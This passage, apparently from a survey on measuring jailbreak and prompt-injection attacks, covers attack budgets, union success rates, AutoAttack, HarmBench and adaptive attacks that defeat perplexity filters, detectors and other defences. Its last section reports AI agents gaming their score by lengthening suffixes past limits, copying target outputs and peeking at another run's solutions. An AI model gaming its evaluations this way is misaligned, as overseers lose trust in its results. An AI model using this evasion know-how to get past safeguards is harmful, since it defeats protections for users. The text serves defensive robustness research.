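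The score also depends on N, which is set separately for each attack and was 250 steps for GCG and 20 for PAIR. A success 20 steps after the first loses 0.2 points if N is 20, but about 0.001 if N is 250. A tester can therefore shrink the penalty for an early success by allowing a longer search. The steps also differ, since each GCG step evaluates a batch of candidates on the target model, while a PAIR step obtains one reply.

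PAIR's scores on the three models tested all fell by exactly 20% (from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8%, and from 60% to 48%). That is the maximum penalty, so every success must have counted as if it came at the last step. Menon and Cheng attribute PAIR's larger discount to a higher cost per iteration, but they also state that PAIR used all 20 iterations throughout. The discount seems to reflect how they ran PAIR rather than how soon it succeeded. They recommend reporting the plain success rate next to the penalised one, which at least makes this kind of pattern visible.

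### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures cost in dollars, and its *AI Security Leaderboard* uses two different figures. The simpler one divides the total spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A jailbreak is universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. The cost was $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, with 63 found among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18 found. The random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology on either model.

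The other figure estimates what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would spend:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the successful prompts are near-copies of each other, because an attacker is less likely to find one idea with many versions than any of several distinct ideas.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in 50 is universal. The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, then tests the 5% that do well on another 95. This averages 12.75 attempts per candidate, or about 640 attempts and $12.75 per success. If the redundancy factor is 2, the estimate doubles to $25.50. With the same redundancy factor, an attacker who ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay $206.

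The real estimates are just as sensitive to the attacker's strategy. For chemical threats on Grok 4.5, the cost is $102 with the quick first test and $719 without it. For cyberattacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost is $581 with the test and about $6,200 without it. When FAR.AI varied these and other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the models stayed in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

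Where the search found no successful candidate, the leaderboard gives a lower limit on cost of about $14,200. This limit is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5's biology results because it depends on the number of candidates tested. If none of 1,000 candidates succeeds, the expected number of successes among them is below 3 with 95% confidence, and the formula converts that bound into a cost. Testing twice as many candidates without success would roughly double the limit, even if the model stayed the same. The limit therefore reflects how much FAR.AI searched and can't show which of two unbroken models is harder to break.

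The dollar measure also leaves out the tester's skill. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of random ones. The price excludes that tester's time and the work of building the tools. The test included only fixed prompts, not searches that adapt to the target's replies. FAR.AI notes that such searches cost much more but can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

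### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two attacks are comparable only if they are tested on the same requests, against the same version of the target with the same settings, and scored by the same judge. They must also use the same stopping rule and the same definition of a call, including whether blocked replies and warm-up attempts count. Attacks that use an attacker model should use the same one. When He and colleagues replaced the attacker model Qwen2.5-7B with a Mistral model of similar size, AutoDAN's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while most other methods changed by about 5 points or less.

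The comparison should also include the unaltered request, repeated as often as the attack's budget allows. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2. Judged by StrongREJECT's instructions, none succeeded with one reply each, but 50% did with 100 replies each. A rough manual check put the second figure at 42%. An attack that reached 50% on this model with 100 calls would therefore have done no better than repeating the plain request.

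The right budget for a comparison depends on the threat. For a provider that suspends accounts after ten suspicious calls, the relevant row of the first table is the ten-call row, where TAP is ahead of Best-of-N. Best-of-N leads in the last row, which is the relevant one if the provider doesn't monitor calls. A curve of success against budget covers both cases. It also shows whether an attack has levelled off or is still gaining when the test ends, which a single success rate doesn't show.

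Plotting success rate against budget usually takes no extra calls. If the tester records the call at which the attack first succeeds on each request, one run to the largest budget gives the success rate at every smaller one. Methods such as PAIR, whose best settings depend on the budget, have to be tuned and run separately for each budget that matters. A curve from one long PAIR conversation would understate what 30 short ones could do with about the same number of calls. If attacker calls or computation are also limited, the tester needs a separate curve for each.

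## Why one technique gives a misleading result

A curve of success against budget shows what one attack achieves with more calls. A real attacker can also choose a different attack, and the curve doesn't show what that attack would have achieved with the same number of calls.

### Why a success rate is a lower bound

The robustness of a system depends on the best attack available to the people it has to withstand. A tester can run only a few of the possible attacks, which limits what the result can prove:

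1. **The attacker chooses the attack.** A request is vulnerable if any attack within the attacker's access and budget gets the forbidden answer.
2. **Each technique tries only some of the possible inputs.** GCG tries suffixes of a fixed length, and PAIR tries whatever prompts its attacker model happens to write. The requests that a technique breaks are therefore only some of the vulnerable ones, and its success rate is a lower bound on the vulnerable share.
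3. **A verified success proves a weakness.** If another technique then fails on the same request, the weakness is still there.
4. **A failure has two possible explanations.** Either no attack within the budget works on that request, or one does and the search missed it.
5. **A further technique can raise the lower bound but never reduce it.**

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an asymmetry in which an attacker needs one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

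The bound holds only if the judge is right and the attack is one that a real attacker could run.

### The union success rate

The natural way to combine several attacks is to report the union success rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. For images, Athalye and colleagues likewise recommend scoring each one by the attack that does best on it, instead of reporting the attack with the best average.

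Suppose that attack A breaks 40 of 100 requests and attack B breaks 30, and that 20 of these are the same requests. The union is 40 + 30 − 20 = 50. A third attack, C, breaks 25 requests, of which it shares 10 with A and 8 with B, including 5 that all three break. The general formula is

union = A + B + C − (A and B) − (A and C) − (B and C) + (all three)

which gives 40 + 30 + 25 − 20 − 10 − 8 + 5 = 62. C therefore adds 12 requests. The table compares it with two other attacks that the tester could have run third.

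| Third attack | Requests it breaks | Already broken by A or B | New | Union of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 25 | 13 | 12 | 62 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

D has the highest success rate of all five attacks and adds nothing. E has the lowest and adds ten requests.

Success rates alone therefore don't determine the union. If a paper reports only that A, B and C break 40%, 30% and 25% of requests, the union could be anything from 40% to 95%. Assuming independence gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 68.5%, but this is usually too high, because some requests are easy for most attacks and others are hard for most. To calculate the union, the tester has to record which requests each attack broke.

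When a request counts as a success if any attack works on it, judging errors accumulate across attacks, as they do over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly credits each of ten attacks with success on 2% of requests, and the errors are independent, the combined success rate will be about 18% even if no attack worked.

### Image defences that hid their gradients

Researchers on image classifiers learned that testing with one technique can mislead years before chatbots became a target. In the usual test, an attacker is allowed to change each pixel very slightly and tries to make the classifier mislabel the image. The test measures robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

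Most of these attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can make that gradient useless without removing the images that fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. The defence may include a step that has no useful gradient, it may make random choices that change the gradient each time, or it may run so many calculations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

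Thermometer encoding is an example of the first cause. It replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defence's developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, and reported robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the model but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

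Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack on a wider range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random transformations and reduced accuracy to zero. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

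The original tests sometimes included signs that the attack was weak. For example, images made to fool a different model reduced the thermometer defence's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack must have been failing for some reason other than the model's robustness.

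Athalye and colleagues list four more signs of this kind:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient-guided search misses.
- The attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue against this because the five signs do not appear in every case of gradient obfuscation.

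Comparing attacks with and without gradients is also useful for language models. If random search succeeds on requests where a long GCG run failed against the same model, the GCG failure is poor evidence that the model is robust.

### AutoAttack

A fixed set of different attacks became the popular remedy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD, the standard image attack, that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients. The settings are the same for every defence, so the result does not depend on the tester's tuning. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

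Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models whose defences involved no randomness. On 48 of the models, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The table shows the robust accuracy of four of these models, in percent.

| Model | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Originally reported |
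|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| 2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| 4 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

A tester who used only PGD with the usual loss would have considered the first model the most robust of the four, although two of the other attacks broke it on every image. On the third model, FAB had no effect and the random search did best.

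Croce and Hein traced the failure on the second model to that model's extreme confidence. The usual loss is the negative log probability of the correct label, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate result, without changing any of the model's decisions. The new loss is designed to be unaffected by such rescaling.

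Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks. Any single attack may fail badly on some model, and different attacks may break different images. In their results, the first reason matters far more. PGD with the usual loss was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same model, while combining all the attacks was never more than 2.2 points better than the best single attack on any of the 49 models. On the fourth model above, combining them gained 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. The set helped mainly because the tester did not have to know in advance which attack would work.

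AutoAttack still gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a leaderboard of more than 120 defended image models that lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which allows for stronger attacks. The paper also builds new combinations automatically from AutoAttack's components.

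### HarmBench's comparison of 18 attacks

HarmBench, published by Mazeika and colleagues in February 2024, was the first large comparison of this kind for language models. It tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, and found that every attack did poorly on at least one model and that no model or defence resisted every attack.

These are some of their success rates, in percent, over all the text requests.

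| Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 66.0 | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0 | 71.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| R2D2 | 5.5 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 60.8 |

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG. During training, GCG kept updating a pool of 180 adversarial test cases, and the model learned to refuse them. GCG succeeded on 69.5% of requests against Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training, and on 5.5% against R2D2. TAP's success rate fell only from 66.5% to 60.8%.

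The contrast is even sharper on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which exclude requests that involve copyrighted text or come with background material. Against R2D2, GCG succeeded on none of these and TAP on 76.5%, so a developer who trained and tested with GCG alone would have reported a perfect defence.

One technique can also rank two models in the wrong order. R2D2 appears much safer than Llama 2 7B when tested with GCG, but much more vulnerable when tested with TAP. The highest success rate in each model's row gives a better lower bound on its vulnerability, which is at least 60.8% for R2D2 and at least 32.5% for Llama 2 7B. This ranking is still provisional, because Andriushchenko and colleagues later used a random search that succeeded on every request they tried on Llama 2 7B.

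These results are historical because the models are several generations old. The claim that every model was weak against some attack is also based on the open models. No attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried on Claude 2 succeeded on more than 4.8% of requests. They couldn't run gradient-based attacks on it or turn off the filters around it, so the low figure may reflect either a robust system or a limited set of attacks.

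### 33 optimisers with equal computation

HarmBench's attacks differ in many ways, including how much computation they use. *Claudini* holds computation equal and varies only the optimiser, the part of an attack that searches for tokens. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) for six of the 33 existing optimisers it tested on the random-token task described earlier.

| Optimiser | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
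|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 1.51 | 2.93 | 3.84 | 2.88 | 5.16 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG | 2.05 | 4.89 | 3.69 | 2.44 | 4.04 | 3.43 |
| MAC | 1.94 | 4.54 | 3.42 | 3.17 | 6.18 | 3.85 |
| GCG | 1.78 | 5.04 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 7.62 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 0.27 | 4.25 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 8.62 | 4.47 |
| ARCA | 1.28 | 3.75 | 9.51 | 8.72 | 12.26 | 7.11 |

ADC has the lowest loss of all 33 optimisers on Gemma 2 2B, but more than twice I-GCG's loss on Qwen 2.5 7B. ARCA, which predates GCG, ranks 18th on average but second on Gemma 2 2B and third on Gemma 7B. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since the losses for one optimiser on one model typically varied by 1 or more between target sequences, but the gaps for ADC and ARCA are too large to be noise.

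Automated tuning lowered plain GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, but it can also make an attack worse. The tuning used only Qwen 2.5 7B. ADC's loss on that model fell from 8.62 to 5.24, while its loss on Llama 2 rose from 6.63 to 10.89 and its average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. A tester who tunes an attack on one model and uses it on another may therefore be running a weaker attack than the untuned original.

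The comparison measures loss, not jailbreaks. To make it fair, the researchers removed parts that some methods rely on, such as judges and handwritten prompts. Best-of-N came 30th of 33 after they replaced its judge with the loss, but in its original form it is one of the better attacks at 100 target calls. The order also changed when they attacked a real safety filter, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. I-GCG succeeded on 48% of requests, MAC on 40% and TAO on 30%, although TAO has the lowest average loss of the three in the table.

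*Claudini* also shows that even a large collection of attacks gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best existing optimiser succeeded on 82% of 50 test cases after tuning. An optimiser that AI agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded on all 50.

### One attack at 100% and at zero

The best attack on an undefended model may be useless once the model has a filter. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions, then added eight defences, separately and together. The most successful attack was LAA, the paper's name for the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which starts from a handwritten prompt. It succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3 and on an average of 87% across the nine models.

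The next table shows average success rates in percent. The figures for GCG and AutoDAN cover only the five open models because these attacks need more access than the closed services allow.

| Attack | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| TAP | 65 | 65 | 59 | 19 |
| PAIR | 64 | 64 | 56 | 16 |
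| DrAttack | 63 | 63 | 57 | 36 |
| GCG | 57 | 9 | 12 | 2 |

The perplexity filter stopped most of GCG's attacks but none of LAA's. Prompt-Guard, a small input classifier from Meta, reduced LAA's success rate from 87% to zero but barely affected TAP and PAIR. Chu and colleagues attribute this difference to how the attacks begin. LAA and AutoDAN build on a few handwritten prompts, so their attacks resemble each other and a classifier can learn the pattern. TAP and PAIR write each prompt from scratch, as does DrAttack, which disguises the request with harmless-looking synonyms and did best against all eight defences together.

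A tester who relied on LAA would have reported 87% success without Prompt-Guard and zero with it, and might have concluded that the filter had solved the problem. But zero, like any measured success rate, is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. LAA's search rewards an affirmative opening from the model and does nothing to get past a filter, so an attack designed for this defence might do better.

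The remaining 16% to 36% may overstate the danger. Without any attack, the models answered an average of 42% of the questions, including most of those about political campaigning or passing off AI text as human. Some of the successes under all eight defences may come from mild questions of this kind, which neither the models nor the filters were likely to block.

### When one method dominates

Several results seem to suggest that one good attack is enough. ReNeLLM far outperformed ten other attacks on the five main targets in the equal-budget comparison. LAA had or tied for the highest success rate on seven of the nine models Chu and colleagues tested. When an attack succeeds on 98% of requests, all other attacks together can add at most 2 percentage points.

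The objection is right for a system that fails its first test this badly. The developer knows the system is weak and can begin to fix it. Further attacks matter when the first one mostly fails, because the tester then has to find out whether the system is robust or the attack was unsuitable.

The tester also can't tell beforehand which attack will work best. LAA lost its lead when Chu and colleagues added Prompt-Guard, and ReNeLLM lost its lead on some newer models. The attack with the best average may also be weak on the questions that matter most. On Llama 3.1, LAA did worse on questions about terrorism than simply translating the question into Zulu. Chu and colleagues suggest this is because LAA's prompts always contain the original question, so the model may recognise certain English phrases and refuse.

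### Near copies

A long list of attacks can contain little variety. Many of the 33 optimisers in *Claudini* are variants of GCG that change one part of it. On R2D2, each of HarmBench's seven gradient-guided token searches, including three versions of GCG, succeeded on at most 0.5% of the standard requests. A tester could have run all seven and still missed the weakness that PAIR and TAP exploited on more than half of the requests.

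But closely related attacks are sometimes worth running. The two PGD attacks in AutoAttack differ mainly in their loss, yet they left one model with accuracies of 89.5% and 0%, because its defence had disrupted exactly that part of the attack. Together, the four related suffixes that Zou and colleagues tried on GPT-4 succeeded on 46.9% of requests, compared with 34.5% for the best single suffix, though part of that gain may come from having four attempts instead of one.

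The number of additional requests each method breaks is therefore a better measure of breadth than the number of methods or how they are related. A tester can estimate it on a small sample before starting a full run.

### Breadth against depth

When the number of calls is fixed, running a second attack leaves fewer for the first. We can use the equal-budget results of He and colleagues to estimate roughly whether the trade is worthwhile. Averaged over five targets, Best-of-N succeeded on 68.8% of requests within 50 calls and 78.6% within 100, so the second 50 calls added 9.8 percentage points.

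If the tester gives those 50 calls to TAP instead, TAP has to break about a third of the 31.2% of requests that remain unbroken after the first 50 calls to match Best-of-N. In the same experiment, TAP broke 65.4% of all requests within 50 calls. The remaining requests are probably harder than average, but switching would be a mistake only if TAP did less than half as well on them. Staying with Best-of-N may well be better for some models, such as gpt-oss-120b, where TAP broke only 22.5% of requests in 100 calls.

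Running one attack for longer often brings diminishing returns. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD stopped making progress after a few iterations at most step sizes. AutoAttack improved on all but one of the 49 original evaluations. That one had used 180 restarts of PGD with 200 iterations each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its result with far less computation.

Testing several attacks also takes fewer runs if each new attack is run only on the requests that are still unbroken. In the example with attacks A, B and C, the tester would run A on 100 requests, B on 60 and C on 50, for a total of 210 runs instead of 300. The union is still 62. But the tester no longer learns how much the attacks overlap, or how well B and C would have done alone.

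A tester can spread the budget across too many attacks, since some achieve little until they have run for a while. Ten attacks that all stop too early can together succeed on fewer cases than two that run to the end, and the long list of methods would make the test look more thorough than it was.

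## Adapting the search to the defence

A broad set of attacks can still be a weak test if none of them is designed for the defence being tested. A developer can train a filter on the attacks' published output, or add a check that happens to stop them all. A real attacker who meets such a defence will look for text that gets past it. In an adaptive attack, the tester does the same, studying the defence and adapting the search to it, usually by changing which candidates the search proposes or how it scores them.

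### Perplexity filters

Perplexity filters, which block improbable text, are the simplest example. For a text of n tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is the average negative log probability per token:

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

If a language model gives every token in an ordinary sentence a probability of 10%, the sentence's log perplexity is 2.3. For a jumble of tokens with a probability of 0.1% each, it is 6.9. The filter blocks any prompt whose log perplexity is above a set threshold.

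A long request can hide a short run of jumbled text from a filter that averages over the whole request. If 80 ordinary tokens come before 20 jumbled ones, the average is only 3.2, so the request would pass a filter with a threshold of 4. A windowed filter prevents this by checking short stretches of text separately.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both the plain and the windowed filter on GCG's suffixes. They set the thresholds just high enough to let through every harmful request without a suffix. The filters caught at least 99% of the requests with suffixes on all five models, but the windowed filter also flagged 9% of ordinary prompts, and the plain one 6%. Jain and colleagues consider this too many to reject outright, and suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks.

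### Adding fluency to the loss

An attacker who knows about the filter can make the search prefer probable text. Jain and colleagues did this by adding a fluency term to GCG's loss:

L = (1 − α) × L(target) + α × L(perplexity)

L(target) is the usual loss for the affirmative opening, L(perplexity) is the log perplexity of the prompt, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Moss instead adds λ times the log perplexity to the ordinary loss. The two forms rank candidates identically when λ = α/(1 − α), and setting α or λ to zero gives plain GCG.

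The fluency term creates a trade-off between effectiveness and fluency. Suppose one suffix has a target loss of 1.6 and a log perplexity of 9, while another has a target loss of 2.6 and a log perplexity of 4. With α = 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the search keeps the first suffix, which is more effective but less fluent. With α = 0.2, the totals are 3.1 and 2.9, so it keeps the second. The filter blocks the result if α is too low, but setting it too high yields readable text that doesn't change the model's answer.

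Jain and colleagues found no weight that worked well. At α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the attack did no better than the request alone. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52%. They concluded that the available search methods could not satisfy both aims, and that filters might therefore protect language models better than they had protected image classifiers. Moss's suffixes were also only slightly more natural than GCG's, with an average log perplexity of 12.9 compared with 14.3.

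Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) later got much better results by limiting the search to candidates that pass the filter, instead of adding a term to the loss. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, they built a filter from counts of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. It lets through 99.9% of normal text. They then adapted five attacks to this filter. The table shows success rates in percent, first for the original attacks without the filter and then for the adapted attacks with it.

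| Attack | Llama 2 7B: original | Llama 2 7B: adapted | Ten models: original | Ten models: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 82 | 63 | 89 | 82 |
| GCG | 36 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 0 | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | 4 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 3 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Without adaptation, the filter stopped practically all of the random search and GCG attacks. A tester who ran only the original versions would have concluded that token search was finished and that readable attacks such as PAIR were the remaining danger. After adaptation, random search was still by far the strongest attack. (Every model had Llama 2's protective system prompt, which may partly explain why PAIR and AutoDAN did so poorly.)

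Boreiko and colleagues also adapted random search to the windowed filter that Jain and colleagues had tested. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without the filter and 62% with it. The attack took about seven times as much computation, but its success means the failures in 2023 were probably due more to the search than to the strength of the filter.

A stricter threshold gives more protection. When the filter rejected 5% of normal text instead of 0.1%, random search rarely exceeded a 25% success rate on Llama 2. Stricter filtering also blocks more users, and it affects some groups more than others. Even at the lenient threshold, the filter, which was based on mostly English text, rejected 29% of test requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

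### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The fullest test of adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. They took twelve published defences, chose the attacks they thought most likely to break each one, and fitted those attacks to it. The attacks came from four families:

- **Gradient-guided search** was ordinary GCG. They used it against only one defence because they consider current gradient methods unreliable for text.
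- **Reinforcement learning** trained an attacker model that had read the description of the defence. In each session it made five attempts, seeing the system's output and a score after each.
- **Evolutionary search** used a language model to rewrite promising candidates. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, because a bare verdict of success or failure would have given the search too little to work with. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
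- **Human red-teaming** was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar carries out a user's task while reading text that an attacker controls. AgentDojo comes with static attacks, which are templates that stay the same whatever the defence.

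Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds protective text that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning broke it on 98% of requests and GCG on 96%.

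Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the evolutionary search raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the other two, circuit breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Only training that kept searching for new attacks gave those classifiers real protection, and only against the kinds of attack it had searched for.

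Four of the defences are detectors, separate classifiers that look for injections. The search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector could not have flagged them without also blocking a lot of legitimate material.

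The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. The trained attacker got past this check and diverted the model to another task, which it performed with more than 80% accuracy. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different task and compares the actions from the two runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker model had no information about MELON, and 95% when it had information about how MELON works.

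The results also depend on the model behind each defence. The next table gives attack success rates in percent for two models, along with the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the system with Gemini completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
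| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |

The static attacks never succeed on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so they provide no evidence of whether any of the defences works. The search succeeds on three quarters of the same scenarios when there is no defence. The 1% figure for Spotlighting comes from a system built on Meta-SecAlign, a model that already resisted the static attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made hardly any difference even to the static attacks' success rate.

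PIGuard achieved its lead while roughly halving the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its modest protection would survive if its developers tuned it to give fewer false alarms.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) separately compares static and adaptive attacks on seven of the same defences, using a small Qwen model. It also finds that good results against static attacks can disappear once the attacker adapts.

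### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare the evolutionary search with human participants on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded on all 29.

This comparison favours the humans. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to about 500 people tried each one, while the search had a single run with no restarts. The search's results varied widely between runs, so several runs would probably have raised its score. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The humans as a group were still more efficient, sometimes needing as few as 50 queries where the search used hundreds.

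Automated attackers have since caught up with human attackers in at least one setting. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. It can test drafts on the target model and revise them before submitting a final version. During training, it faced a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time, so attacks that worked early on soon stopped earning rewards. On scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human competitors. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when limited to a single attack that it could not test.

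Human testers may still find kinds of attack that automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy in the output of their search, which mostly tried known disguises and encodings.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

In the experiments above, either people adapted the attacks or language models wrote the attack text. In *Claudini*, AI agents rewrote the search algorithm. The target was the safety filter gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and an attack succeeded if the filter labelled a harmful request as safe.

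The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and results of the 33 existing methods. It repeatedly read the results so far, wrote a new version of the algorithm and ran it on a computing cluster. No person took part in the loop, though the researchers could step in. They did two separate runs of 100 versions each. To keep the experiments short, they scored every version on the same single harmful request. They then tested the algorithms on 40 other requests.

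| Algorithm | Loss on the one training request | Loss on the 40 new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best from the first agent run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best from the second agent run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The best agent-written algorithm succeeded on 32 of the 40 requests (80%), compared with 19 for I-GCG, the best existing method. The researchers picked the best version from each run by its success on these same 40 requests, so 80% is probably a little too high. Still, chance in the selection of requests is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

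The existing methods had almost no loss on the training request, yet they did much worse on the new ones. TAO had the lowest training loss in the table and the lowest success rate. A tester who judged these algorithms by how well they solved one example would have ranked them in almost exactly the wrong order.

The agents depended heavily on earlier research. On the random-token task with a Qwen model, Claude reached a loss of 0.12 when it had the full library of methods. When it started with only GCG, its best loss was 2.12, even though it could search the internet and found Probe Sampling there. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 with only GCG. Testers who use such agents should give them a good collection of existing attacks.

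The agents also gamed the score. Late in the first run against the filter, Claude stopped finding real improvements. It began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying many random seeds, and starting each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell sharply, but the results on new requests did not improve. In the random-token task, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the required output into the starting text, which lowered the loss without producing a better algorithm. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked at the solutions from a Claude run on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and rolled it back to an earlier point.

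Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem with their trained attacker. Against StruQ, it learned to repeat one phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repetitions. They therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

*Claudini* argues that a defence shouldn't be called robust unless it at least withstands attacks developed by agents. The experiment supports using agents to strengthen white-box tests, but it doesn't cover every kind of adaptation. The agents improved the search for prompts that produce a fixed target output, but somebody still had to choose that output.

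The UK AI Security Institute also used automated black-box search in its successful attacks on leading deployed classifiers, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026).

### Is the adaptive attacker realistic?

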